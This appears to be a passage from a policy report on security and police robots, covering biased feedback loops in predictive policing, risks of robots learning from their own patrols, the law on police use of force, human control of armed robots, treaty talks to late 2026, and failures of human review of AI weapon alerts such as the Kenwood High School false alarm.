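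Inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight cases with PredPol, in six with hot-spot policing based on a month of records, and in three with a version that used longer records. A short trial could therefore make PredPol look fairer than it would be after several years. The direction of the bias also varied with the crimes recorded. PredPol increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods when assigning officers based on records of aggravated assault, but mostly shifted towards white ones when it used records of all crimes.

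Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and assumed that residents everywhere reported 40% of them. Their simulation can show how the methods add to bias, but not how much bias the records already contained. They also left out any effect of police presence on crime. If patrols deter some offenders, the loop might weaken, because a heavily patrolled district would have fewer crimes to discover.

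### When a dismissed alert becomes a training label

A robot's records can train its software to make mistakes even if the robot patrols everywhere equally. Suppose it sends guards 1,000 alerts about people at car doors, and 20 of those people are thieves. The guards correctly dismiss the 980 harmless cases but also dismiss eight of the thieves. If the vendor uses these decisions as training labels, the software will learn to treat scenes like those eight as harmless.

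The retrained software might then send far fewer alerts, and the guards would agree with it more often. The robot might now send no alert for 40% of the thieves, even though the alert count and the agreement rate would both look like progress. A test that used the guards' decisions as the correct answers would not reveal this. The guards couldn't correct the mistake in their daily work either, because they would no longer see those scenes. The software could also learn any racial bias in their decisions, even if it isn't given anyone's race.

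A site can reduce the problem by recording how a guard reached a decision. "Spoke to the driver and saw the key unlock the car" is a much stronger label than "dismissed from a picture". Staff should also check a random sample of the scenes that raised no alert, since anything the software has learned to ignore will appear only there.

### A test in March and the system in June

Test results can go out of date quickly, as they did for the robot in the G4S office. Hawes and colleagues tested whether the software could match a walking path to one of its learned groups from only the first fifth of the path. They tested successive versions on the same later week of data.

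| Weeks of training data | Paths learned from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 | 72% | 24% |
| 2 | 511 | 54% | 43% |
| 3 | 707 | 56% | 43% |
| 4 | 811 | 71% | 43% |
| 5 | 1,016 | 63% | 48% |

Recall doubled in five weeks, so the robot benefited from learning. But precision fell by 18 percentage points when the second week's paths were added, possibly because the software now had 12 groups to choose from instead of nine. An owner who had tested only the first version would have had an outdated precision figure within a week. These figures measure how well the software recognised ordinary movements, not how many of its alerts were correct, but an alert system that relearns every night could also improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

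### Learning in a robot that can use force

If a robot fired pepper spray in response to its own alerts, a software change that doubled its false alarms could also double the number of harmless people it sprayed.

Learning makes a robot's behaviour harder to predict, because the behaviour comes to depend on data that didn't exist when engineers approved the design. An engineer who studied a robot in March couldn't know what it would treat as an attack in June, after it had learned from watching a nightclub queue.

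Learning also makes certification harder. A laboratory can test one version thoroughly, but if the robot revises its threshold every night, the laboratory would have to test a new version every day or show that every version the learning could produce was safe. Fixed limits on what the software can change would help. For example, it could be allowed to raise the confidence score needed for spraying but not to lower it.

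Before anyone could settle who was responsible for an injury, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the vendor's training pictures, a guard's past dismissals of alerts, a manager's setting or months of patrol data. Asaro warns that automation can obscure accountability for police violence by adding new layers of opacity, and software that keeps changing would add another.

Using force also spoils the data the robot might learn from. If it sprays a man who is walking quickly towards a guard, nobody will find out whether he would have attacked her or asked for directions. If he then lashes out because his eyes hurt, someone may label the footage as an assault, and the software would learn that spraying him was correct. An armed robot could safely learn which corridors are often blocked, but there is a strong case against letting it learn whom to spray from its own patrols.

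### Updating a robot without letting it change itself

A robot's error rate can change even when its software doesn't, because the site keeps changing. If a warehouse adds a night shift of 30 people, a robot that learned what was normal before the change could raise 30 false alarms a night. Winter coats, new uniforms and building work could cause similar trouble. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, argue that robots need to learn on site and as they work, especially where their surroundings change. Their paper is about service robots in general, so it is stronger support for keeping a guard robot up to date than for letting one rewrite its own rules for raising an alarm.

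Hawes and colleagues gave the G4S robot a fixed map, which stayed reliable because walls don't move, but let it learn how people moved around and which routes were best.

Staged updates can give a site most of the benefits of learning. The robot collects data but doesn't change while it is on patrol. Engineers prepare a new version and run it on recorded footage. They then run it silently on one robot alongside the old version and compare the alerts each would have sent. If a named person approves the results, one robot switches to the new version before the others do. Engineers keep the old version so they can restore it. The STRANDS team did part of this with a server that tested the robot's software on recorded data and in simulation.

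Testers need a fixed set of footage to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. They also need recent footage from the site to see whether the surroundings have changed. False alarms are fairly easy to measure. If the old version raises about 10 a night among 2,000 passers-by, a few nights should be enough to notice that a new one raises 20.

Missed weapons are much harder to measure because real weapons are rare and testers have to stage the scenes. Even a perfect score in 20 staged scenes would be weak evidence, because a detector that finds only 86% of weapons would still get that score about 5% of the time.

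Public rules don't yet clearly cover software that changes continuously. According to the NYPD's *POST Act* page, the department adds to its published policies when it acquires an enhancement to a surveillance technology or uses one in a way it hasn't disclosed. A new camera would presumably count as an enhancement, but it is unclear whether a baseline that changes every night would. Publishing a notice for every nightly change would not be useful. A more useful notice would explain which parts of a robot can learn, from what data and within what limits.

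Knightscope says it logs and timestamps every decision its AI makes, but a decision is hard to investigate without knowing which version of the software made it. A version log should therefore list the network, threshold, baseline and route in use at any moment, along with the test results and the name of whoever approved them. If a robot sprayed someone at 1:40 a.m. on 9 June, investigators could run the recording through that night's version and the one that passed its test in March. If only the June version triggered the spray, they could test the versions in between to find the change responsible.

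## Should a machine decide to use force on a person?

A log of software versions can help investigators find out why a robot sprayed someone, but whether the spraying was lawful is a separate question. Judges and legislators developed the law on force with human officers in mind. An officer has to consider what a person is about to do, whether something milder would work, and how much harm the force could cause. Software might one day answer those questions as well as an officer, but some lawyers think a person should still have to make the decision.

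### What an officer has to establish

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, described the human rights standards for police while he was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2014) explains that force is necessary only as a last resort, in the smallest amount that will work, and against a threat that is seconds away rather than hours.

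Proportionality sets an upper limit on force even when nothing milder would work. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder and proportionality to a limit on how high an officer may climb. If shooting a thief were the only way to stop him from escaping, an officer would still have to let him go, because police may kill intentionally only to protect life.

Precaution applies before force is used, because police must plan their work to make needing force less likely. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British soldiers who had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. The court found that the soldiers' honest mistake did not violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. By the same reasoning, a police force could be at fault for where it sent an armed robot, regardless of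 what the robot did there.

The *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) applies the same principles to Tasers and pepper spray. For example, police may not use a weapon likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey an order.

American courts use a different test, which comes from a case about misread behaviour. In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop in North Carolina to buy orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer saw his movements correctly but misjudged them as suspicious, and stopped the car Graham was in. Officers handcuffed Graham and ignored explanations of his condition, and he ended up with a broken foot.

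In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that police force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts disregard the officer's motives and consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person was an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting or running away.

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have good grounds to believe the person poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. A Memphis officer had shot and killed a 15-year-old who was fleeing a burglary, although the officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed.

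American law is more permissive than human rights law in some ways. It doesn't generally require officers to choose the mildest force that would work, and it can allow them to shoot a fleeing suspect whose threat to others is more than seconds away. In 2025 the Supreme Court moved slightly closer to the idea of precaution when it ruled in *Barnes v. Felix* that judges must consider the events leading up to a shooting, not only the moment of danger.

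The constitutional test binds the police and other public bodies. A private company whose robot sprayed someone would normally have to defend its actions under the ordinary law of assault and self-defence.

#### Three seconds in a car park

Suppose a police robot armed with a Taser finds a man with a screwdriver beside a car with a broken window. The robot orders him to drop the screwdriver. He runs, still holding it, towards a woman standing 15 metres away near the exit. At five metres a second, he will reach her in three seconds. The nearest officer is a minute away.

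| Test | What someone would have to find before shocking him |
|---|---|
| Necessity | He is about to hurt the woman, and nothing milder would stop him in time |
| Proportionality | The harm he threatens is serious enough to justify a shock and a fall onto concrete |
| Precaution | Police planned the patrol to make force less likely, for example by having the robot keep its distance |
| *Graham v. Connor* | A reasonable officer there would have used a Taser, given the suspected crime, the threat and his flight |
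| *Tennessee v. Garner*, if the robot had a gun | There are good grounds to believe he would kill or seriously injure someone |

The robot could probably measure the man's speed and distance better than an officer. But whether a shock is justified depends mostly on whether he is running at the woman or past her to the exit. If he means to stab her, a shock could pass every test in the table that applies to a Taser. If he only wants to get away, the robot would be shocking a thief over a car window, which would be hard to justify under human rights law and of uncertain legality under American law. And if he broke his own window because he had locked his keys inside, there was no theft.

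### Whether a machine could apply these tests

Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, accepts that engineers might build a robot that recognises raised hands, but argues that many other parts of the legal guidelines on force would be harder to put into software. Necessity is one, because nobody can list all the alternatives to force in advance. In the car park, they might include switching on a floodlight, sounding a siren to warn the woman, or opening a gate so the man can leave another way. Asaro calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force on people.

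A shock from a machine could in principle meet the American "reasonable officer" standard, because the test is whether the force was reasonable given the facts at the time. Legislators could also rewrite a standard that assumed a human officer. Asaro's argument is stronger as a claim about what software can do than as a claim about the law. It would weaken if a system applied the tests as well as trained officers did in realistic encounters, but the video tests of intent are far from showing this.

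#### The duty to protect the suspect

In a second report to the United Nations in 2014, Heyns argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the circumstances of each case, including what the person intends. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant because of the side the combatant is on. The man with the screwdriver is still a member of the public, and the police have to protect him as well as the woman.

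If robots injured far fewer suspects than officers did, this duty to protect suspects would be a reason to use robots. But Heyns's requirement to consider intention is a serious obstacle, because software is still unreliable at inferring it. He adds that unmanned systems generally can't capture anyone. An officer could grab the man's arm, while a robot with only a Taser would have to shock him or let him go.

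#### Justifying force against each person

Brehm (2017) argues in *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, that police must justify force against each individual in the circumstances at the time, and can't do so by putting that person in a category, such as people who cross a line at night.

Brehm relies partly on European cases about guarded zones. A Turkish boy called Erkan Erol lost a leg after following his sheep into a minefield that soldiers had laid to protect their station. A landmine is a very simple autonomous weapon, which explodes under anyone heavy enough to set it off. The court accepted that Turkey had not deliberately endangered the boy, but ruled that it had violated his right to life by not doing enough to keep people out. Cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus led Brehm to a stricter conclusion, that the authorities have to assess whether lethal force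 is absolutely necessary even if someone ignores a warning or seems to have a weapon.

Heyns's second report describes a less-lethal version of the same idea. A German company had developed a system that automatically released tear gas if someone went further into a restricted area after a warning. Such a system would gas a deaf man who hadn't heard the warning as well as a burglar who had ignored it.

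A defender of autonomous force could reply that a modern robot, unlike a landmine, could assess the man as an individual by tracking his path, detecting the screwdriver and taking account of the woman's position. Brehm objects that such a system only factors him into "a predetermined process", because people set the rules before he arrived.

If that objection is only about timing, it also counts against police officers, who follow rules and training that predate the encounter. But an officer can depart from a rule after noticing something its writers didn't foresee, such as the woman calling the man by name and waving him over. A capable AI model might detect this too. Brehm's argument is therefore convincing against tripwires and fixed zones, but how convincing it is against a more flexible system depends on how well that system handles facts its designers never considered.

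Brehm leaves open one narrow exception, which she takes from Heyns. A hostage-taker might be visible for only a split second, too briefly for a human sniper to react. Once people had decided that he was a threat and that shooting him was justified, a computer could choose the moment to fire while they kept watching.

Brehm wants people to have the same control over weapons that makers call non-lethal as over lethal ones, because the effects depend on who gets hurt and how. A shock that knocks a healthy man onto grass could kill him at the top of a staircase. The decision rule for armed robots requires less evidence for a milder weapon, but Brehm would require just as much human involvement.

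### Dignity and responsibility

Heyns also thought that using unmanned systems on people could be an affront to their dignity. For example, he thought that if a robot were used against striking mine workers, people could easily see this as treating the workers as less than human, even if the robot's weapons were less lethal. Amnesty International warns in its *AI Submission to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) that autonomous weapons would depersonalise the use of force and weaken the community consent on which good policing depends.

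A miner might reply that being hit with a police baton is undignified too. If robots injured half as many strikers as officers did, many strikers would probably choose the robots. To answer this, a defender of the dignity argument has to hold that hurting someone when no person has decided to is wrong in itself, apart from the injury. People can reasonably disagree about that, and comparing injury rates won't settle it.

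The argument is also practical. A person facing an officer can plead, explain or surrender in a way nobody planned for, and the officer might change their mind. Graham's experience shows that officers don't always listen, but an explanation has no chance of working on a robot that can't understand it.

Another problem is deciding who is responsible. Under the UN guidance, every officer is responsible for their own decisions, and when force injures someone, the report should give the reasons for it. The University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* quotes Heyns asking "who is responsible if things go wrong" when officers are less personally involved. If the robot wrongly shocked the man in the car park, the people who trained it, chose its settings or planned its patrol might have contributed, but none of them would have decided to shock him.

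Legislators could fix part of this by making the police department pay for any wrongful injury, whoever was at fault. The man would get compensation, and the department would have a reason to be careful. But there would still be nobody who could explain why they had thought the shock was necessary, and nobody a court could punish for a reckless choice.

Human decisions don't guarantee accountability either. Heyns cites an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, some of them lawfully, and adds that reports of impunity are common. Having a human decide makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but courts and police chiefs still have to hold that person accountable.

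### A robot has no life to defend

The best argument for letting a robot use force starts from the fact that frightened people can judge badly. The officers who killed Amadou Diallo wrongly thought he was reaching for a gun. A robot in their place could have waited to see what he took out of his pocket, because waiting would have risked a machine rather than an officer's life.

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) explain in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that American self-defence law generally requires a reasonable belief that physical harm is imminent and a proportionate response. A robot is property, so it has no right to preserve itself as a person does. The paper is about people defending themselves against robots, but its reasoning also matters for an armed robot, which couldn't justify shocking someone by claiming self-defence. Brehm similarly argues that taking human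 guards out of danger removes one of the main justifications for deadly force.

Under the decision rule from the discussion of less-lethal weapons, a threat to a robot must be much more certain than a threat to an officer to justify a shock. Suppose a wrongful shock and a missed attack on an officer each do 99 units of harm. The shock is then justified only if the threat is at least 50% likely to be real. If the attacker could damage only a robot, and that damage counts as 5 units, the required probability rises to 99 ÷ (99 + 5), or about 95%. Even if the attack were certain, the shock might be unlawful, because proportionality limits how badly police may hurt someone to protect a machine.

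A robot can also follow the principle of precaution where an officer can't. Under the UN guidance, officers should delay contact if that would make force less likely and put nobody in danger. Officers facing a man with a knife may have to act because he is close to them, while a robot can stay where it is and keep talking. It doesn't get tired or angry, and it can apply the same rule to everyone, whereas players in the video-game experiments on the decision to shoot seemed to have a lower threshold for seeing a gun in a Black man's hand.

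These advantages are real, and critics of armed robots should not dismiss them by comparing robots with an ideal officer. But much of the benefit disappears when a person, rather than the robot, is in danger. In the car park, waiting three seconds harms no one if the man is running at the robot, but the woman could die if he is running at her.

A robot can also cause the fear that leads someone to attack it. Zhu and colleagues imagine a tired person walking home at night with a robot behind them. The robot keeps a constant distance, which is meant to be considerate, then speeds up to overtake. The person, who thinks something is stalking them, could have a lawful reason to hit it. If an armed robot classed that blow as an assault and fired its Taser, it would be using force on someone acting lawfully.

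People can also signal that they are withdrawing from a fight in ways that robots can't. Zhu and colleagues mention an American case, *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another and then stepped back. Stepping back restored his right to defend himself, because people understand it as a sign of withdrawal. No robot movement is as widely understood, so a frightened person might keep hitting a robot that was retreating. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies publicly promise to put a person's physical well-being above the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. Forbidding an armed robot from using force to protect itself would be a sensible way to keep that promise.

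Applying one rule to everyone isn't always fair. The UN guidance requires extra care with people who are especially vulnerable to a weapon, so a lawful robot would have to recognise some differences between people while ignoring others, such as race.

### What favours remote control and what favours autonomy

Most of these advantages come from removing the officer from danger, which doesn't require letting software decide anything.

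| Claimed advantage | Robot with a remote human operator | Robot that decides by itself |
|---|---|---|
| No officer is in danger | Yes | Yes |
| It can wait without risk to itself | Yes | Yes |
| It doesn't panic | Partly, since the operator is safe but may still feel pressure | Yes |
| It applies the same rule to everyone | No, because operators differ | Mostly, but it can repeat the same mistake everywhere |
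| It can understand an unexpected explanation | Yes, with good sound and enough time | Uncertain |
| It can act in a split second or after losing its radio link | No | Yes |

The case for autonomy rests mainly on speed, consistency and the ability to work without a connection. The last reason is the weakest in policing, because a robot that loses its connection can hold fire until it returns. Software can also make human decisions more consistent without replacing them, for example by blocking an electric shock that would break a fixed rule.

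Speed is the strongest reason to let a machine decide. Suppose a robot detects a man in a car park who appears to be about to stab a woman. An operator who was already watching him might have time to act, but one who had to open an alert and work out what was happening probably wouldn't. If he really were about to stab her, she could die because the robot had to wait for a human decision. Anyone who supports a strict requirement for human approval should accept that it will sometimes lead to such deaths.

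How often it would happen is unknown, and it has to be weighed against the people an autonomous robot would shock by mistake. Suppose that out of 1,000 men who ran towards someone in this way, 20 meant to attack. If software shocked 18 of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, it would shock 49 harmless people to stop 18 attackers. A siren and a spoken warning to the woman might prevent some of the attacks without hurting anyone, so a robot could give those immediately by itself and leave the decision to use the Taser to a person.

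A remote operator who lacks the time or information to decide does not have meaningful control. Brehm argues that outside combat, a person must be actively and continuously engaged whenever a weapon uses force. An operator who followed the man from the moment the robot detected him could meet that standard, but one who received only a cropped picture of a screwdriver and a button marked "approve" could not.

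### Less fear and less restraint

Distance could make a robot's operator calmer, but it could also make it easier to hurt someone. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, describes both possibilities in its proposed rules for police robots. Supporters think that officers at a safe distance might use a less-lethal weapon instead of a gun. Opponents fear that police will use force more readily on a figure on a screen than on a person in front of them. They also worry that the weapons could misfire and that criminals could hack them. The Policing Project presents these as arguments and calls for more research.

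The UN guidance is more sceptical of using force remotely, warning that it is likely to reduce the chance to assess a situation properly and resolve it without violence. An officer at a door may hear crying from another room or smell alcohol on a man, both of which a camera and microphone could miss.

Remote operators could be both less afraid and less restrained than officers in person. Suppose officers in person use force in 100 out of 1,000 standoffs, and 40 of those uses are mistakes made in fear. If remote operators avoided 30 of these mistakes but used force in another 50 standoffs that officers would have resolved by talking, the total would rise to 120. A police department that counted only the mistakes made in fear would see them fall from 40 to 10 and judge the robots a success. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fair trial would have to record every use of force and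 every standoff that ended without it.

The Dallas killing in 2016 illustrates the disagreement. Police sent in the robot with explosives after negotiations with the gunman failed, and their chief said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. That danger was a good reason not to send officers down the corridor, but a weaker reason to stop waiting, since they were already out of his line of fire. But the gunman had threatened to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs, so waiting also carried some risk. Whether the killing met Heyns's standard depends on whether the threat was really seconds away.

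### Laws and proposals

The UN guidance recommends that states only authorise less-lethal weapons that work remotely, automatically or autonomously if they can ensure that normal use would comply with the law, and that states keep "an appropriate measure of human control". It doesn't define that measure, and it doesn't ban robots from using less-lethal weapons. Both recommendations use "should", which the document uses for preferred courses of action, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

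The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major treaty on civil and political rights, takes a similar position in General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life. As quoted in the guidance, the committee is concerned about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" and about who would be legally responsible for them. It believes such weapons should not be developed and used unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use them, but it does not ban the weapons outright.

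The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on American police using robots for lethal or less-lethal force. Police could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with one. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the issue, including the views of the people most likely to face these robots.

The Policing Project gives two reasons for its proposal on armed robots. First, it argues that armed robots are too risky for now because American police lack effective oversight and the law often shields them from liability. It suggests that the task force consider removing immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to an injury. Second, there is little research on how armed robots affect people and their rights. Both reasons could weaken over time, so the proposal is compatible with allowing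 some armed robots later.

As well as covering weapons, the proposed rules would generally bar a police robot from deliberately touching people or blocking their way without consent, except in a rescue or to keep them away from a hazard. Under these rules, officers probably could not have used a Spot robot to corner the hostage-taker in Hyannis. The moratorium applies to policing agencies, so it might not cover the private pilots who fly pepper-gel drones in schools.

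On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill people with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but could use them to carry explosives. A week later, after protests, the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. A human operator would have controlled the robots, but that did not satisfy opponents.

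State laws can also separate lethal from less-lethal weapons. In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones. An earlier version of the bill had banned less-lethal ones too, but legislators removed that part, so the law did not ban Tasers or pepper spray. By Brehm's reasoning, the law should depend on how much control a person has over the weapon rather than on the type of weapon.

#### Treaty talks up to December 2026

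International negotiations have focused on war. *Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) reports that 166 countries voted in December 2024 for a UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, with three against and 15 abstentions. The resolution set up consultations but did not start treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch favoured discussing the weapons in the General Assembly partly because earlier talks elsewhere had neglected human rights law. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published another report, which argued that autonomous weapons would threaten human rights in policing as well as in war.

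The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), experts had already agreed on possible elements of a set of rules, but not on whether those rules should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook.

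Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the meeting ended on 21 November with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block a stronger text, and activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so.

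The result is only a partial failure for supporters of a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts can recommend a binding protocol, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and limits on the rest.

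Even a strong protocol might do little about police robots. Brehm points out that the convention doesn't cover riots or the use of weapons for law enforcement, even during a war. The talks also concern "lethal" weapons. Heyns had used that word in his earlier work but came to regret it because it left out the less-lethal weapons that police are more likely to put on a robot. Unless states widen the scope of the talks, an autonomous Taser drone would remain a matter for human rights law and national and local rules.

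## How human review works and where it fails

Most laws and proposals on armed robots require some form of human control. Unarmed robots usually have some too, because a person reviews an alert before anyone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on ordinary details of the job, such as how many alerts the person must review per hour.

### One alert on its way to a guard

At 2 a.m. the patrol robot in the car park labels an object in a driver's hand as a knife, gives it a score of 0.7 and sends an alert to a control room. In a basic system, the reviewer sees a still picture with a box around the object, a label, a score and a location. Alerts from Omnilert's gun-detection software can also include video and enlarged images of the suspected weapon, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*. Reviewers at VOLT AI, a rival company, can replay a few seconds before and after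 the flagged moment, its chief executive says in WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026). A replay could show the driver taking the object out of his pocket and pushing it into the car's lock, which would suggest that it is a key.

The reviewer can also move the robot closer for a better view or question the driver through its loudspeaker, if the firm allows this and there is time.

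Dismissing the alert stops a guard from setting out, and a radio call can bring back one who has already left, but nobody can take back a warning that the robot has spoken automatically.

The system also needs a rule for alerts that nobody answers. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a US military directive under which an autonomous weapon that can't complete an attack as its operators intended should stop or ask for more human input. A similar rule for guard robots could send an unanswered alert to another reviewer and never let it trigger pepper spray.

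If the reviewer confirms the alert, a dispatcher passes it to a guard or the police, often in a few words over the radio. "Possible knife, one blurred picture" and "man with a knife" could describe the same alert, but an officer who hears the second will probably arrive expecting a fight.

### Seventy seconds for each alert

In the earlier base-rate example, one robot passed 2,000 people a night and only 1.9% of its weapon alerts were correct. If a company ran 50 such robots over a ten-hour night, they would send about 510 alerts, of which 9.5 would be correct on average. One reviewer working without breaks would have about 70 seconds for each alert.

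The table shows what the review could achieve. All of its rates are invented.

| Review | Correct alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share passed on that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Passes 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8.6 | 25 | 25% |
| Passes 90% of true alerts and 50% of false ones | 8.6 | 250 | 3% |

A careful reviewer would cut the number of times a guard confronts someone harmless from 500 to 25, but would miss about one more real weapon a night. That is a large benefit, although three out of four confrontations would still be mistakes. A reviewer who passed half of the false alerts would barely improve precision, but the company could still truthfully tell its customers that a human checks every alert.

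Seventy seconds is also an average, and alerts don't arrive evenly. If they came at random times and each took exactly a minute to check, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three minutes before the reviewer opened one. Checking each one in 30 seconds would cut the wait to about 11 seconds, so a reviewer has a good reason to hurry even when nobody tells them to.

### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

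On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. A camera running Omnilert's software filmed him. According to a lawsuit the four later filed, the software gave a 90% probability that he had a gun.

Two groups of people reviewed the alert. Omnilert's own staff reviewed it first and mistakenly verified it. According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the company said that the image closely resembled a gun and that it was "verified and forwarded within seconds". The school district's safety staff, who decide whether to validate an alert and call the police or to cancel it, reviewed it second.

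The district's review worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
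| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers therefore arrived 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert. They pointed guns at the teenagers, then handcuffed and searched them. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen said in an interview quoted by ABC17 News.

#### Why the cancellation didn't stop the police

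The Baltimore Banner, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported that the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Most of them had no part in the decision. The district says principals get these messages only "for awareness purposes", but this principal received what looked like a picture of an armed student at her school.

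The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal said she noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and then speaking to police, who told her they had cleared the grounds.

The lawsuit alleges that she sent the school's police officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that she overrode the cancellation. The inspector general's account is more consistent with a missed message than a deliberate override. In either case, the procedure let one person restart a police response without speaking to the people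 who had stopped it.

The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. If that is true, they missed a third chance to catch the mistake. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it detects objects and doesn't consider race or gender. That reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group without being given anyone's race. The finding also covers only the software, so it doesn't settle whether, as Allen's grandfather asked, the principal would have called the police about white students.

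#### What the district changed

The district retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It told principals to take concerns directly to senior safety or school managers, and the police reminded school officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general couldn't verify the training staff had supposedly received before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance logs. The inspector general's office recommended training twice a year, reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

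Most of these changes depend on a worried principal remembering a procedure. Using the app and sending the picture to fewer people are probably more reliable. None of the announced changes would get the cancellation to a patrol officer dispatched through another channel.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*. In its latest statement, Omnilert apologises to the students and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

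#### How much the reviewers filter out

The inspector general's figures also provide rare data on large-scale human review. Matthews reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded needed the police. Out of 1,000 flagged objects, 40 would reach the district and at most one would need the police. The figures don't show how many real guns the reviewers dismissed, if any.

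The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. If he means alerts that reached the district, the software would be flagging roughly 300 objects a day, close to the number for the invented company with 50 robots.

Omnilert's system had a human component when it made the Kenwood mistake. People reviewed the alert twice, and those who judged it correctly still couldn't prevent the armed response. VOLT AI's chief executive nevertheless told WTOP News that his own system would never make the same mistake "because we actually have a human component in it".

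### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Omnilert's first reviewers confirmed a false alert, and ZeroEyes' analysts also failed to stop one, triggered by a clarinet, that put a Florida school into lockdown. The clearest figures on these errors come from facial recognition, because police can check someone's identity within minutes of stopping them.

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six deployments in which cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. Operators looked at each match and decided whether it was credible enough for officers to stop the person. They rejected 16 of the 42 matches and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers checked the other 22 and found that 14 were not the person on the list.

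Nearly two thirds of the matches that operators accepted and officers could check were wrong. The operators still improved on the software, because without them officers would have had 16 more people to stop. But the sample is small, and Fussey and Murray couldn't tell how many of the rejected people were on the list.

The Metropolitan Police's later figures are much better. Its 2025 annual report on live facial recognition records 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in a year. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Better software and stricter settings probably explain most of the improvement, since reviewers who see few false alerts have few chances to wrongly confirm one. The force produced these figures itself, so they would be more convincing if an independent team repeated the 2019 observations.

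#### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Only some had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and every student also had gauges that were always right.

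The computer was nearly always right, but when it failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time. However, these results come from students doing a task with no real consequences.

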